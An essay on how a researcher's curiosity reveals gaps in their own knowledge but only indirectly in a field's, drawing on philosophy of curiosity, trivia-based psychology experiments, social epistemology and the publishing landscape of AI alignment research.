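# Personal curiosity and the gaps in a field's knowledge

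## The claim and the background it needs

Curiosity is the desire to find out the answer to a question. It influences which problems researchers pick up, how long they stay with them and what they read on the way. A curious person wants knowledge or understanding that they lack. Research fields lack knowledge too, and much of what counts as progress in a field consists of supplying it. But a person may lack knowledge that their field already has, and may then spend months working out what somebody else has already worked out. This is an old problem in science and a current complaint in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

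### One puzzle, four situations

Suppose an alignment researcher wonders whether a certain method of training a language model to be honest still works once the model can recognise that someone is testing it. She can't predict the answer, keeps thinking about the question, and would like to spend the next six months on it.

Perhaps nobody knows the answer. If so, finding it might change how developers train their models, or it might hardly matter because the method costs too much for any developer to use. The answer may also be in a published paper that she missed because it uses other words for the method. Or a colleague at another organisation may have run the experiment two years ago, seen it fail, and moved on without writing it up.

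If nobody knows the answer and it matters, her six months are well spent. If the method is too expensive to use, she will produce a correct result that nobody needs. If a paper already has the answer, she could read it in an afternoon, and if a colleague knows it, she could find out with one email. But her curiosity can feel the same in all four situations, because she may not know any of the facts that distinguish them.

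A personal gap is something that a given person does not know or understand. A field gap is something that nobody in the field knows, even if unpublished results are counted. Our researcher has a personal gap in all four situations, but there is a field gap only where nobody has the answer, and filling it is worth much only where the answer would change something. The colleague's unwritten result counts as known under this definition, but only weakly, since collective knowledge comes in degrees and just one person has the result.

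The claim is that a person's curiosity about a question is direct evidence that they lack the answer, but only indirect evidence that the field lacks it.

### Whose ignorance the feeling reflects

Philosophical accounts of curiosity support the first half of the claim. In *Curiosity was framed*, Whitcomb (2010) argues that curiosity is a desire whose content is a question, and that only coming to know the answer satisfies it. He compares it to hunger. A pill that makes a hungry person feel fed does not feed them, and likewise merely being convinced that one has the answer does not satisfy curiosity. Other philosophers say that what satisfies curiosity is true belief, or whatever the person perceives as true. The choice makes little difference here, because each of these is a state of the curious person, and someone else's being in that state does not satisfy that person's curiosity.

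A comparison of sentences supports the same conclusion. Whitcomb observes that something goes wrong when a speaker claims both to know that a thing is so and to be curious whether it is. But "My colleague knows whether the method works, and I am curious whether it does" is an ordinary thing to say. Another person's knowledge does not make the speaker's curiosity inappropriate, and it does not affect that curiosity at all unless the speaker hears of it.

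According to Inan's *Curiosity and Ignorance* (2016), curiosity typically arises when someone is aware of not knowing something and is interested in it. In one example, a newspaper headline mentions an investigation into the head of UEFA, European football's governing body. A reader who cares about sports politics but does not know who that is becomes curious and turns the page, where the name is printed. The journalists and many other readers already knew it. In another example, Sherlock Holmes wonders who murdered Smith, which the murderer has presumably known all along. On Inan's account, what is unknown is unknown relative to the curious person.

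Inan also distinguishes not knowing whether a statement is true from knowing that it is true but not knowing the fact that makes it true. The definition of a personal gap therefore has to include understanding. A researcher may know from a reliable source that the training method fails and still reasonably be curious about what goes wrong.

People differ in what interests them as much as in what they don't know. The headline doesn't interest most readers, but that doesn't affect how much the investigation matters. Watson (2022) does say that the curious person wants worthwhile knowledge, but she is describing curiosity as an intellectual virtue, and even this virtue concerns knowledge that one person lacks or believes she lacks. Everyday curiosity, which psychologists have studied by experiment, need not aim at worthwhile knowledge.

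A person's puzzlement is indirect evidence that a field lacks an answer, but it can be strong evidence. Someone who has read nearly everything on a topic and talks every week to the other people working on it would probably have met the answer if anyone had it. A student's puzzlement in the first month of reading is very weak evidence, even if the student is more curious, because the student has taken in much less of the field. Once we know that a person lacks the answer, how curious they are is little further evidence of whether anyone else has it.

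### The mind projection fallacy

Ignorance is a relation between a person and a question, so one person may not know the answer to a question that someone else can answer. Concluding "this is unknown" from "I do not know this" mistakes that relation for a property of the question. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, named the general mistake the mind projection fallacy. He thought people take the contents of their own minds for features of the world, and he compared this to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like real objects moving across a large screen.

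Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) distinguishes two forms. In one, people mistake the products of their imagination for real properties of Nature, as when they explained the weather by inventing a god in charge of it. In the other they mistake their own ignorance for something indefinite in Nature itself. Jaynes wrote the second form as an arrow:

(My own ignorance) → (Nature is indeterminate)

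The version that matters for research runs:

(I do not know the answer) → (Nobody knows the answer)

One of Jaynes's illustrations fits this second arrow almost as well as the first. In it, a counter clicks at irregular moments, and over a long run the clicks follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for how many independent events fall in a given stretch of time. Jaynes points out that one could write a hundred different deterministic computer programs whose clicks would match the formula and show no sign of a pattern. The programmer would know the rule, but an experimenter who didn't would have almost no chance of discovering it by collecting more data, and might announce that no rule exists.

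He was equally critical of concluding that no cause exists because an experiment failed to find one, since no experiment can show that. He imagined asking defenders of the standard view of quantum theory how hard they had looked for a cause, and being told that they had not looked because, according to the theory, there was none to find. A researcher who doesn't search for earlier work because the question feels open is in much the same position.

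Borrowing from Jaynes has limits. Many physicists reject what he says about quantum theory, although his logical point does not depend on it. He was also writing about Nature, which is the same whatever anyone believes, whereas a field's knowledge consists of what its members know and have written down. Each researcher's ignorance is therefore a small part of what makes something a gap in the field. In a field of one person, a personal gap would be a field gap, but inferring one from the other becomes less reliable as the field grows and as its members read less of one another's work.

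Jaynes reports that this kind of reasoning had vaguely troubled him for forty years before he saw, in late 1987, that the same error was occurring in many places. He says the error became much easier to spot once it had a name, and this is the main reason to have separate words for personal gaps and field gaps.

### What the claim leaves standing

Curiosity is still useful because it is a fairly good sign of a gap in a researcher's own knowledge, and researchers need to close those gaps in order to do anything else. Jaynes compared throwing out a method of inference because one of its predictions failed to disconnecting a fire alarm because the bell is annoying. Dismissing curiosity because it sometimes leads to a problem that has already been solved would be a similar mistake. The gap is real, but the researcher still has to find out whether the field shares it.

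It also doesn't follow that researchers should ignore their interests and work through problems in order of importance. One of the better arguments against doing so comes from alignment research. *Embedded Curiosities* is the last in a series of posts about embedded agents, meaning agents that are part of the world they reason about. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI risk. The post argues that curiosity turns researchers towards "the blank spots in our map" and encourages them to recheck their assumptions. People who think only about practical impact are more tempted to rely on doubtful premises, because they want to reach firm conclusions quickly. MIRI denies in the same post that curiosity is the ultimate reason for choosing these problems.

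A person's curiosity identifies a blank spot in "my" map. Saying "our" map, as that phrase does, requires a further reason to think the spot is blank on everyone's. MIRI offers one. The author starts from "I feel confused" and then argues that the usual concepts of agency break down when applied to an agent inside its environment, so later researchers risk the same confusion. Others can check this claim about the field against what the field has written, which takes more than reading the post and coming away with the same feeling.

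### AI alignment research

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people mean them to do, without causing damage or escaping human control. This definition paraphrases *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body. The problem is hard partly because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Some researchers run experiments on trained models, some prove theorems about idealised ones, and some examine a network's internal parts to see how it computes its outputs. The work also draws on many other fields. UK AISI's first funding round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the 60 successful projects cover subjects including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. In one project, economists at Yale and MIT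 are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. A question that puzzles a computer scientist may therefore be answered in a literature that computer scientists seldom read.

The number of people is small by comparison. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. If this one analyst's estimates are roughly right, the workforce doubled in three years, and a large share of it was new to the subject and unlikely to know the earlier work.

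### Where alignment researchers publish

The field's research is not all published in one place. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), a post by the founders of a new journal, finds fault with every existing type of venue. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the field's problems. Machine learning conferences are quicker but favour short-term gains in what models can do, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops filter poorly and often leave no formal publication behind. Preprints on arXiv, reports from research organisations and forum posts appear almost at once, but only the most popular receive deep expert review. The AI companies also publish a good deal of their own work on their blogs. The founders have a journal to promote, which may have influenced their criticisms, but the research is clearly spread across many venues.

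The field's forums are unusual. The AI Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and shares its software and database with LessWrong, an older discussion site run by the same team. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, a 2021 page of the forum's FAQ, counts about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments by several hundred researchers by then. Between 50 and 100 members could post directly, and everyone else went through LessWrong or a review step. The forum's founders preferred immediate publication and voting by readers to the journal system, and they hoped the site would become the "archive and library of the field". As a rule of thumb, they welcomed any thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab. Such a rule gets some ideas published that would otherwise stay in one person's head, but it also gives later readers far more to search through. People disagree about how well the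 arrangement works.

The new journal may help a little. According to *The Alignment Journal* (2026), the editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea if the authors can explain the failure, which is close to what the colleague in our example never wrote up. They will also accept work that brings known results together without being strictly new. But they intend to reject benchmark papers, as well as interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish, so much experimental work will still have to appear elsewhere.

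### Why time matters

In a field with no deadline, accidentally repeating finished work wastes a little effort, and the person who does it usually learns something. Many alignment researchers think they do have a deadline. Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent*, the founding announcement of a nonprofit for alignment research, write that artificial superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that it is unclear whether alignment will be ready. They add that if organisations share ideas every six months, and only a few years remain, there will be very few rounds of exchange. Three years would allow six rounds, and a group that spends two of them rebuilding what another group already has cannot make up the loss later.

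The size of the field makes this worse. If one project in ten (an invented figure) repeated finished work without anyone noticing, a field of 600 people would lose the equivalent of sixty full-time researchers every year. That loss matters more to someone who expects superintelligence in three years than to someone who expects it in fifty.

Someone can worry about duplicated research and still want many approaches tried at once. Irving and colleagues plan a portfolio of research bets, any of which might fail, and they complain that safety research inside the AI companies has collapsed into too few. Teams that knowingly try different approaches to the same goal spread the risk, and a team that knowingly repeats an experiment checks its result. A researcher who unknowingly repeats an experiment may do neither, because she does not know to try a different approach or compare her results with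 the earlier ones.

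## What makes a person curious

Researchers who unknowingly repeat an experiment are often very curious about how it will turn out. Curiosity would be a fair guide to what a field lacks if it faded whenever somebody else had the answer or the answer was easy to get. Psychologists have run experiments on some of this, mostly by asking students and online volunteers how much they want to know the answers to trivia questions.

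### The information gap

Most of these experiments start from a theory by the behavioural economist George Loewenstein. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that people feel when they perceive a gap in their knowledge or understanding. The gap is between what they know and what they want to know, which Loewenstein called the reference point.

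The size of the gap depends on a person's standards as well as their ignorance. Smus gives an example in *The Psychology of Curiosity*, a set of reading notes on Loewenstein's paper. Someone who can name four of the five US states on the Pacific and someone who can name 49 of the 50 states each lack one name, but the gap is larger for the Pacific states because a fifth of the set is missing. Other people can affect these standards too. Loewenstein compared knowledge with wealth, where people measure themselves against their neighbours more than against the very rich.

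The theory also predicts how curiosity changes as someone learns a subject. Beginners focus on the little they know. At some point their attention shifts to what they don't know, and they become more curious. Curiosity then falls as they fill the gap, until they notice how much more there is to know and raise their reference point. If this is right, the people most curious about a topic will often be those who have read enough to notice a gap but not enough to have found the answer.

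### Gaps that go unnoticed

*The desire for knowledge and wisdom*, a later work by Golman and Loewenstein, defines an information gap as a specific uncertainty that a person is aware of, and represents it as a question with many possible answers. Awareness is part of the definition because people can't want the answer to a question that has never occurred to them, and they have no reason to look for an answer they believe they already have. People may also overlook a gap because they mistake the knowledge of those around them for their own.

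Loewenstein wrote in 2007 that failing to appreciate what one does not know would be "an absolute barrier to curiosity". Metcalfe, Vuorre and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity*, quote this and report ten experiments that bear on it. In one, 80 students typed answers to 128 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. For half the questions, the experimenters then told them whether they were right, without giving the correct answer. The students then rated from 0 to 100 how much they wanted to know the correct answer.

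When students learned that they were right, their curiosity fell from roughly 53 points to 9. The effect of learning that they were wrong depended on how sure they had been. Students who had been guessing were no more curious than before, since they had already realised that they didn't know. Students who had been about 90% confident became 17 points more curious, because they hadn't realised until then that they didn't know.

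People can also perceive a gap in their knowledge where none exists. In three of the ten experiments, the researchers gave participants a false answer without saying whether it was true. Participants who had confidently given the right answer became more curious, even though they already knew the answer.

The word "absolute" is probably too strong. Even without feedback, students were about 15 points more curious about their confident mistakes than about correct answers they were equally confident in, and the difference was 7 points in a later online experiment. Metcalfe and colleagues, who had not predicted this, suggest that asking people how curious they are may lead them to reconsider an answer they gave too quickly.

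Other experiments deliberately showed people the gaps in their knowledge. Loewenstein described a study in which some people guessed the easternmost, northernmost and southernmost US states and immediately learned whether they were right. This made them more curious than people who had made no guesses. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (2026) reports a larger test, with 501 people in one experiment and 511 in another. Everyone took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana, and some saw an illustration of their scores before choosing which chapters of an article to read. The paper reports that people who saw that they had moderate gaps were more likely to read the chapters. But the experiments measured reading, not curiosity directly, and people may have read because they were embarrassed by a low score or wanted a better one next time. In the second experiment, they knew that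 another test was coming.

Curiosity is an incomplete guide to what a research field doesn't know. If every alignment researcher took the same false assumption for granted, none of them would be curious whether it was true, and the field would have a gap that curiosity would not reveal.

### Feeling close to the answer

If curiosity depends on noticing a gap, it should also depend on how large the gap seems. Kang and colleagues (2009) tested this with 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was meant to sound like a human singing (the violin). Participants guessed each answer silently, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence from 0 to 100%. Curiosity was low when people had no idea or felt sure, and it peaked in between. *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (Spitzer, Janz and colleagues, 2023) describes and repeats this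 study.

Kang and colleagues also let participants wait or give up tokens to see an answer. People did so more readily when they had said they were curious, which is some reason to take such ratings seriously. When Spitzer and colleagues repeated the study with 41 people and 20 of the questions, curiosity peaked at about 50% confidence. They found a similar peak when 38 people answered questions about COVID-19.

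Wade and Kidd (2019) asked whether curiosity follows what people know or what they think they know. In their study, 87 adults guessed the answers to 100 trivia questions and rated how close they thought each guess was. Three research assistants separately rated how close the guesses really were. Curiosity correlated at 0.23 with people's own estimates but at only 0.09 with the assistants' ratings. What people thought they knew was the better predictor, although it explained only about 5% of the variation in curiosity.

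Metcalfe and colleagues criticise Wade and Kidd's study for leaving out 13% of its data, the answers that people got wrong but believed to be right. These are the gaps that people don't notice. The study's result covers only cases in which people realised they had answered wrongly, so it may understate how far a person's curiosity can differ from their actual ignorance.

People may be more curious about an answer when they feel it is about to come to them. In *The tip-of-the-tongue state and curiosity*, Metcalfe, Schwartz and Bloom (2017) read 82 questions aloud to 46 students. Five seconds after each question, they asked whether the answer was on the tip of the student's tongue and whether the student wanted to see it later. To keep students from asking for every answer, they said that each student could see only a tenth of them. Students wanted to see 44% of the answers that felt on the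 tip of their tongue and 18% of the others. The difference appeared whether students had given no answer, a wrong one or even the right one.

When the same team surveyed 127 other people about when they had the strongest urge to search for an answer online, only a quarter picked the tip-of-the-tongue state. People may not be good judges of what makes them curious. The strong curiosity in this state can also be about a word that the person already knows but can't recall at that moment, so finding the answer is hardly a discovery.

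*Knowability predicts curiosity and learning* (Recht and Yeung, 2026) reports two online experiments in which participants estimated how many candidate answers they could think of for trivia questions. The more candidates they had, the more curious they were. Recht and Yeung conclude that curiosity depends partly on the gap in a person's knowledge and partly on whether the answer seems retrievable. If this carries over to research, someone with several hypotheses about why a training method fails should be more curious than someone with none. But she can have several hypotheses even if a colleague has already run the experiment that decides between them.

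Not every study finds that curiosity peaks at middling confidence. In *The limits of curiosity?*, Chen, Twomey and colleagues (2024) showed 100 people 60 blurred pictures of everyday objects and animals. Participants first said whether they knew what each picture showed ("yes", "no" or "not sure"). They then guessed, rated how close the guess was and rated their curiosity from 1 to 6. The paper calls the first answer and the rating of the guess "metacognitive abilities", but both are kinds of confidence, and the study did not test how well people judge their own knowledge.

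People who answered "no" were about as curious as people who answered "not sure", and both were more curious than people who answered "yes". Information-gap theory instead predicts less curiosity for "no" than for "not sure". Greater confidence in the guess also went with more curiosity, perhaps because people wanted to confirm it. The effects were tiny, at about a tenth of a point between "yes" and the other answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that pictures differ from trivia because nearly everyone assumes they have seen the object before. The peak in curiosity therefore seems to depend on the material. The more stable finding is that people's view of their own knowledge matters.

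### When the answer is easy to get

None of this shows whether curiosity depends on how available an answer is. Liquin (2025) comes closest to testing this in *Ease of Access to Information Does Not Impact Curiosity*. She begins by contrasting the blue of the sky, which a quick search explains, with dark matter, which experts have studied for decades without fully understanding. Some recent theories hold that people are most curious when they expect to learn quickly. If so, an answer that takes longer to get should arouse less curiosity.

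Liquin gave 82 students 40 trivia questions and told them how many times they would have to press a key to see each answer. Half the questions, chosen at random, required 15 presses, and the other half required 60. The students rated their curiosity before they started pressing. The number of presses required made almost no difference to their ratings, with a change of −0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.04).

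Perhaps the students hadn't realized how much effort the answers would take. Liquin therefore ran another experiment, in which 174 online participants uncovered five-letter answers one letter at a time. Each letter took either 3 or 12 key presses. Participants rated their curiosity after uncovering the first letter, so they had already experienced the effort. About half of them had to uncover the whole answer, and the others could skip to the next question. Among those who had to continue, curiosity was 0.07 standard deviations higher when the answer took less effort, with an interval from just below zero to 0.14.

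People apparently took the cost into account when they decided whether to look at an answer, but it hardly changed how much they wanted to know. Among those who could skip, the odds of continuing were nearly twice as high for the low-cost answers. Each standard deviation increase in curiosity multiplied those odds by about 14.

Liquin found one exception, among people who were very sure of the answer and could not skip. They were slightly more curious when the cost was low, by 0.15 standard deviations. She thinks they may have wanted to confirm a guess that the first letter supported. She also reports Bayes factors of 133 and 29, meaning the data were that many times more probable if cost had no effect than under her alternative hypothesis. These figures are less decisive than they seem because the alternative used the software's default assumptions, which allow for effects much larger than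 anyone would expect here. The confidence intervals are easier to interpret, and they rule out a large effect but not a small one.

The 45 extra key presses in the first experiment took about eight seconds, far less than the difference between an afternoon's reading and a six-month experiment. Having to spend much more time and effort might well reduce curiosity. Liquin cites an earlier study in which people were equally curious about a video whether they expected to see it in one minute or in thirty, but half an hour is still short. Her results still suggest that a researcher who learns she can find an answer in an afternoon's reading will probably read it, and may be just as curious as she would have been if the question took months to answer.

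### When somebody else already knows

How easily a person can get an answer is separate from whether someone else already has it. Every answer in Liquin's experiments existed, including the ones that took 60 key presses to get. To test whether other people's knowledge affects curiosity, an experimenter has to vary what participants believe others know.

In the conference poster *Comparative Ignorance and Curiosity*, Brimhall, Tannenbaum and VanEpps (2018) tested whether people are more curious when someone else knows the answer. They expected so, because the comparison would make people more aware of what they didn't know. Loewenstein had already listed someone else having the information as a trigger of curiosity, as when one person chuckles over a newspaper and others wonder what is so funny.

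In one study, 1,005 people imagined not knowing something and rated their curiosity. They were then told that somebody else knew it and rated their curiosity again. In one scenario, participants imagined having a 50% risk of a genetic disease, then learned that their doctor could now tell from old lab work whether they had it. Curiosity rose by 3.94 points (p < .001). But someone who answers the same question twice, with one new fact in between, may guess that the fact is supposed to matter. The doctor's knowledge also makes the answer more definite and easier to get.

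The other study avoided the repeated question by dividing 603 people between versions of four scenarios in which someone else did or did not have the answer. In one scenario, the human resources department sends an email forbidding workplace relationships, and in some participants' version a friend called Derek mentions that he knows why. Across the scenarios, people were 3.16 points more curious when somebody else knew, but the difference was not statistically reliable (p = .12). The poster concludes that other people's knowledge increases curiosity only in certain contexts, such as gossip or medical diagnosis.

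This is weak evidence that other people's knowledge makes no difference. The estimate is close to the 3.94 points in the study that did find an effect, and differs mainly in precision. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 7 points, which includes both no effect and one nearly twice as large as the earlier estimate. A poster has also had little outside scrutiny, and readers can't check its analysis as they could a full paper's. With only four scenarios, the conclusion about gossip and diagnosis could easily be due to chance.

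Both estimates are positive, so neither study suggests that people lose interest when they hear that someone else has the answer. If the effect is real, it would make curiosity a slightly worse guide to a field's gaps, because people would be drawn towards questions that others had already answered.

The trivia experiments provide firmer evidence for a more modest claim, that people can be curious about a question even when somebody else knows the answer. Participants had every reason to think that the experimenters knew the answers, and in many of the studies the answer appeared a few seconds later, but they were still curious. In Wade and Kidd's study, the average curiosity rating was 4.4 out of 7 for answers that people knew they had got wrong. The experiments can't show whether people would be more curious if nobody knew the answer, because they include no questions of that kind.

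### Importance and popularity

Curiosity also depends on things other than what a person already knows. Spitzer and colleagues asked participants how important it was to know each answer, and people were considerably more curious about the answers they rated as important. Each extra point on the seven-point importance scale was associated with an increase in curiosity of about a third of a standard deviation for the trivia questions, and a slightly smaller increase for the COVID-19 questions. When people thought a trivia answer was important, they were very curious even if they had little idea what it was. Curiosity peaked at middling confidence mainly when people thought the answer was unimportant.

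The same people gave these ratings at the same time, so curiosity may have made the answers seem important. In an earlier experiment, which Spitzer and colleagues also describe, Dubey and Griffiths changed the value of the answers directly. Participants could wait ten seconds to see an answer, and they knew that a paid quiz on ten of the questions would follow. When every question was equally likely to be in the quiz, people were most willing to wait for the answers they knew least about. When the quiz favoured questions they had felt confident about, they were most willing to wait for answers to questions they had felt moderately confident about. But their willingness to wait might reflect the payment as much as curiosity.

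In five experiments with 2,361 people, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues found that participants sought information more when it felt important or when the question was on their minds, even if it could not help them make a decision.

*Your liking is my curiosity*, by Mehta, Dubey and Lombrozo, provides the clearest evidence of social influence. The study used 50 science questions, such as why eyelids get puffy after crying, from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each participant saw ten questions with made-up vote counts, about 2,400 for five of them and about 24 for the rest. The researchers assigned the counts at random, so the questions themselves can't explain the result.

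In one experiment, 292 people saw only the topic of each question, such as "asteroids". They were 1.23 points more curious about the popular questions, on a scale from 0 to 6. That could be a sensible inference from their popularity, since the voters had supposedly read the whole question. In another experiment, 292 people read the full questions themselves. The difference shrank to 0.46 points, and people chose to see the answers to popular questions 54.8% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

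A question's popularity made its answer seem somewhat more useful, both in general and in conversation, but this explained only part of the increase in curiosity. Popularity did not change how confident people were that they knew the answer, so other people's interest can make someone more curious without changing their view of what they know.

This qualifies the idea that curiosity reflects only the curious person's mind, and it leaves open the possibility that researchers could redirect their interest. But the votes indicated which questions other people found interesting, not which ones they were unable to answer. The experimenters had answers to display for all 50 questions. Votes on a research forum might likewise make readers more curious about a question settled years ago, although no experiment described here has tested that.

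A question's importance is a more helpful source of curiosity for a researcher. Someone who learns that a training method is too expensive for any developer to use may well become less curious about whether it works, because the answer matters less. But the answer is just as important when a colleague has already found it and not published it, so a sense of importance doesn't keep the researcher from repeating the colleague's work.

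### From trivia to research

Trivia questions are convenient for studying curiosity because they have short, checkable answers and people differ in how much they know, but they may be a poor model of curiosity in general. In *Investigating Curiosity-Driven Visual Processing during Science Learning*, a 2026 project summary, Peterson asks whether trivia makes people curious. Some people treat it as a performance, a strategy game or entertainment. The summary describes someone who learned from a trivia answer that hippos were the most dangerous animal and then asked whether they were fast. A curiosity rating collected before the answer would have missed this new question.

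Researchers mostly choose their own questions. Liquin lists this among the limits of her study and says ease of access might matter more when the question means more to the person asking. A researcher's interest may also last for years, and it develops as she reads and talks to colleagues. In an experiment, the interest lasts about a minute, and the person has usually forgotten the question by the end of the session.

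Journals and employers reward scientists for new results, so a scientist who hears that a question has been settled may lose interest faster than a trivia player who only wanted to know the name of an instrument. If so, these experiments understate how well a researcher's curiosity adjusts to what is known in the field, though it could still adjust only to what she had heard about.

A more direct test would use working researchers and questions from their own field. The experimenters would tell some researchers that a question was open and others that a colleague had answered it, without revealing the answer. They would then measure how curious each group was and what its members chose to work on. Researchers could drop a question either because they were less curious about it or because they no longer hoped to publish on it, so the experimenters would need to separate the two.

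## What it means for a field to know something

An experimenter who told researchers that a question was open would first have to define "open." A colleague may have worked out the answer years ago and published it, perhaps in a journal that hardly anyone reads, or mentioned it to two friends, or died without telling anyone. People say "that's known" in nearly all of these cases, so a researcher who hears it can't tell whether she will find the answer in an hour or never.

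### Five conditions

Before agreeing that a field knows a result, someone might require any of the following:

1. Somebody has established the result.
2. It is in print, meaning in a journal, a forum post or anywhere else that outsiders can read it.
3. A competent search would find it.
4. The people who need it know it.
5. Those people understand it well enough to build on it.

A result can meet one condition for being known by a field and still fail the next. The philosopher Alexander Bird imagined a reclusive scientist, Dr Q, who establishes a result but dies without publishing it, leaving it where no other scientist will see it. Povich retells the case in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* and agrees with Bird that Dr Q knew the answer but the scientific community did not.

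Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. MacIver (2020) and a friend discovered that, under certain conditions, a discontinuous function (one whose graph has jumps, for instance) has a best possible continuous approximation. They eventually learned that an obscure Polish mathematics journal had published the result in the 1970s and that virtually nobody knew about it.

A result that is easy to find still goes unnoticed if nobody looks for it. Bird's other invented scientist, Dr N, publishes in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets what she found. Real cases may be common. Pruss (2025), in *Being known*, guesses that more than half of the mathematics articles from fifty years ago contain a theorem, or at least a lemma (a smaller result used as a step in a proof), that counts as known although no living person knows it.

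People can also know that something is true without understanding it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of knowing that a dishwasher is broken but not understanding it well enough to fix it. A laboratory that learns from a reliable report that a training method fails can stop using the method, but the report may not help the laboratory fix it. Experts are often in this position. Bird and Hills argue in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that, because of the division of labour in science, experts will inevitably state some results they know only second-hand.

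A later condition can hold when an earlier one fails. For example, every specialist may know and use a lemma that has never appeared in print. Most of the conditions also depend on the people involved. A newcomer who doesn't know the right word may fail at a search that a specialist finishes in ten minutes, and a result that one group understands well enough for its own purposes may be useless to another. "Does the field know this?" therefore often has no simple answer, while "Could I find it by searching?" and "Could I find it by asking?" usually do.

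### Whether anybody has to know it

Philosophers disagree about Dr N. Her result is in print and no living person knows it, so does the scientific community know it?

The idea that a field might know something that none of its living members knows is older than Bird's work. Wilson (1977), in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance*, argued that the public stock of knowledge leaves out much of what individuals know, because they never make it public, but can include a discovery from a hundred years ago even if nobody now alive has looked at the records.

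Pruss reaches a similar view from ordinary speech. Alice, dying of thirst on a desert island, knows that she is dying, but it would be odd to say "it is known" that she is dying. Pruss proposes, very roughly, that something is known if somebody has known it and anyone with the appropriate skill and time can get at it. Pruss admits that the word "appropriate" raises a difficulty. With enough skill and time, a person could get at the result in the Polish journal, but could also prove it again from scratch.

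Pruss also argues from value. Suppose a scientist makes a discovery, 20 experts learn of it at a conference, 100 more people read the journal article, and a YouTube video brings it to a million viewers. If the value of human knowledge were the sum of its value to each person, the video would account for nearly all of it. Pruss thinks the largest gain comes much earlier, either at the discovery or when the scientist presents it at the conference. That seems right for a research field, where a result that ten specialists can use may matter more than one that a million people have heard of.

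Bird's account in *Social Knowing* (2010) is more detailed. In the version Povich defends, a community knows something if it is true, the relevant members can access it, and the community meets three conditions. The community must produce statements, such as journal articles, have ways of making those statements more likely to be true, such as peer review, and use them in practical action or further research. Bird's main example is the community of semiconductor physicists, whose published results other physicists build on and engineers test in computer chips.

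After Dr Q and Dr N have died, no living scientist knows either result, but Bird says the community knows Dr N's, and only hers, because it is in print. What a community knows therefore depends on more than the minds of its members. A community can also lack knowledge that all its members have. In *Knowing Science*, a review of Bird's book of the same name, Jhun (2025) mentions a thought experiment about the emperor's new clothes in which everyone knows the truth but there is no social knowledge. A research field could be in that state if everyone knew a popular method was unreliable and nobody said so.

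Many philosophers reject at least part of this. *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (Pharr, 2025) lists Goldman, Lackey and Faria among those who say that a group knows something only if one or more of its members do. Jennifer Lackey is Bird's most persistent critic. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (Hiller and Randall, 2022) describes her view that a group has a justified belief only if some of the members responsible for the group's beliefs also have it. In a company, the responsible members would be members of the board.

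Lackey compares Dr N's paper to an unopened letter on someone's desk in which a friend confesses to a crime. The desk's owner could learn of the crime by opening the letter, but doesn't yet know about it. Lackey also argues that if a community knows something, it can reasonably act on it. Suppose scientists approve a drug that is safe only if Dr N's forgotten finding is true. None of them is aware of the finding, so the decision turns out well by luck, and Lackey concludes that the community didn't know about it.

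Povich replies that the scientists' decision merely agrees with the finding and that they are not acting on it. An individual can also know something and, by luck, make a decision that agrees with it without acting on it. If an automated system had screened old papers, picked out Dr N's and recommended the drug because of it, the community would be acting on its knowledge even if no member had read the paper. Povich says that comparing the paper to the letter assumes what Lackey needs to prove. He prefers to compare it to a memory that a person has but isn't currently recalling.

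Both comparisons seem apt, but for different papers. A well-indexed paper on an obvious topic is like a memory that people can usually recall when they need it, because almost anyone who asked a relevant question would find the paper. The Polish article was more like a letter in somebody else's locked drawer. Much of the dispute about whether a community "knows" what is in its literature therefore depends on how well its members can search, a practical matter that varies from field to field.

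In another of Lackey's cases, scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N found, teach it, and approve drugs that depend on it. Povich allows that they may have misleading evidence from other papers, and that the evidence in the two sets of papers might then cancel out. In such a field, few people would be curious about the question, because everyone would think they had the answer, even though the correct one was in print.

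A working researcher can leave the meaning of "know" to philosophers. It makes sense for anyone who needs Dr N's result to find the paper, whether the field knows the result or is only in a position to know it.

### Answers in pieces

Sometimes nobody has the whole answer, but several people have parts of it. Hiller and Randall use the example of a US Navy ship, the *Palau*, on which each member of the navigation team contributes some of the information needed to work out the ship's position. They say that no sailor knows the position, but the crew still steers by it.

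Mathematics has a much larger example in the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Groups are structures that describe symmetry, among other things. According to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, more than a hundred mathematicians produced the original proof, which ran to roughly 10,000 to 15,000 pages. No individual had read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein, the nearest thing the project had to a manager, admitted that neither he nor the referee could follow one of the papers. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell argue that the community still understood the proof when the last large gap closed in 2004, because each contributor understood some part and a few people knew how the parts fitted together.

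Habgood-Coote's *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour* states the general view that a group can know the answer to a question because its members know parts of the answer, provided that the whole answer is available when the group acts. The crew of the *Palau* meets this requirement because it has a routine for putting the parts together.

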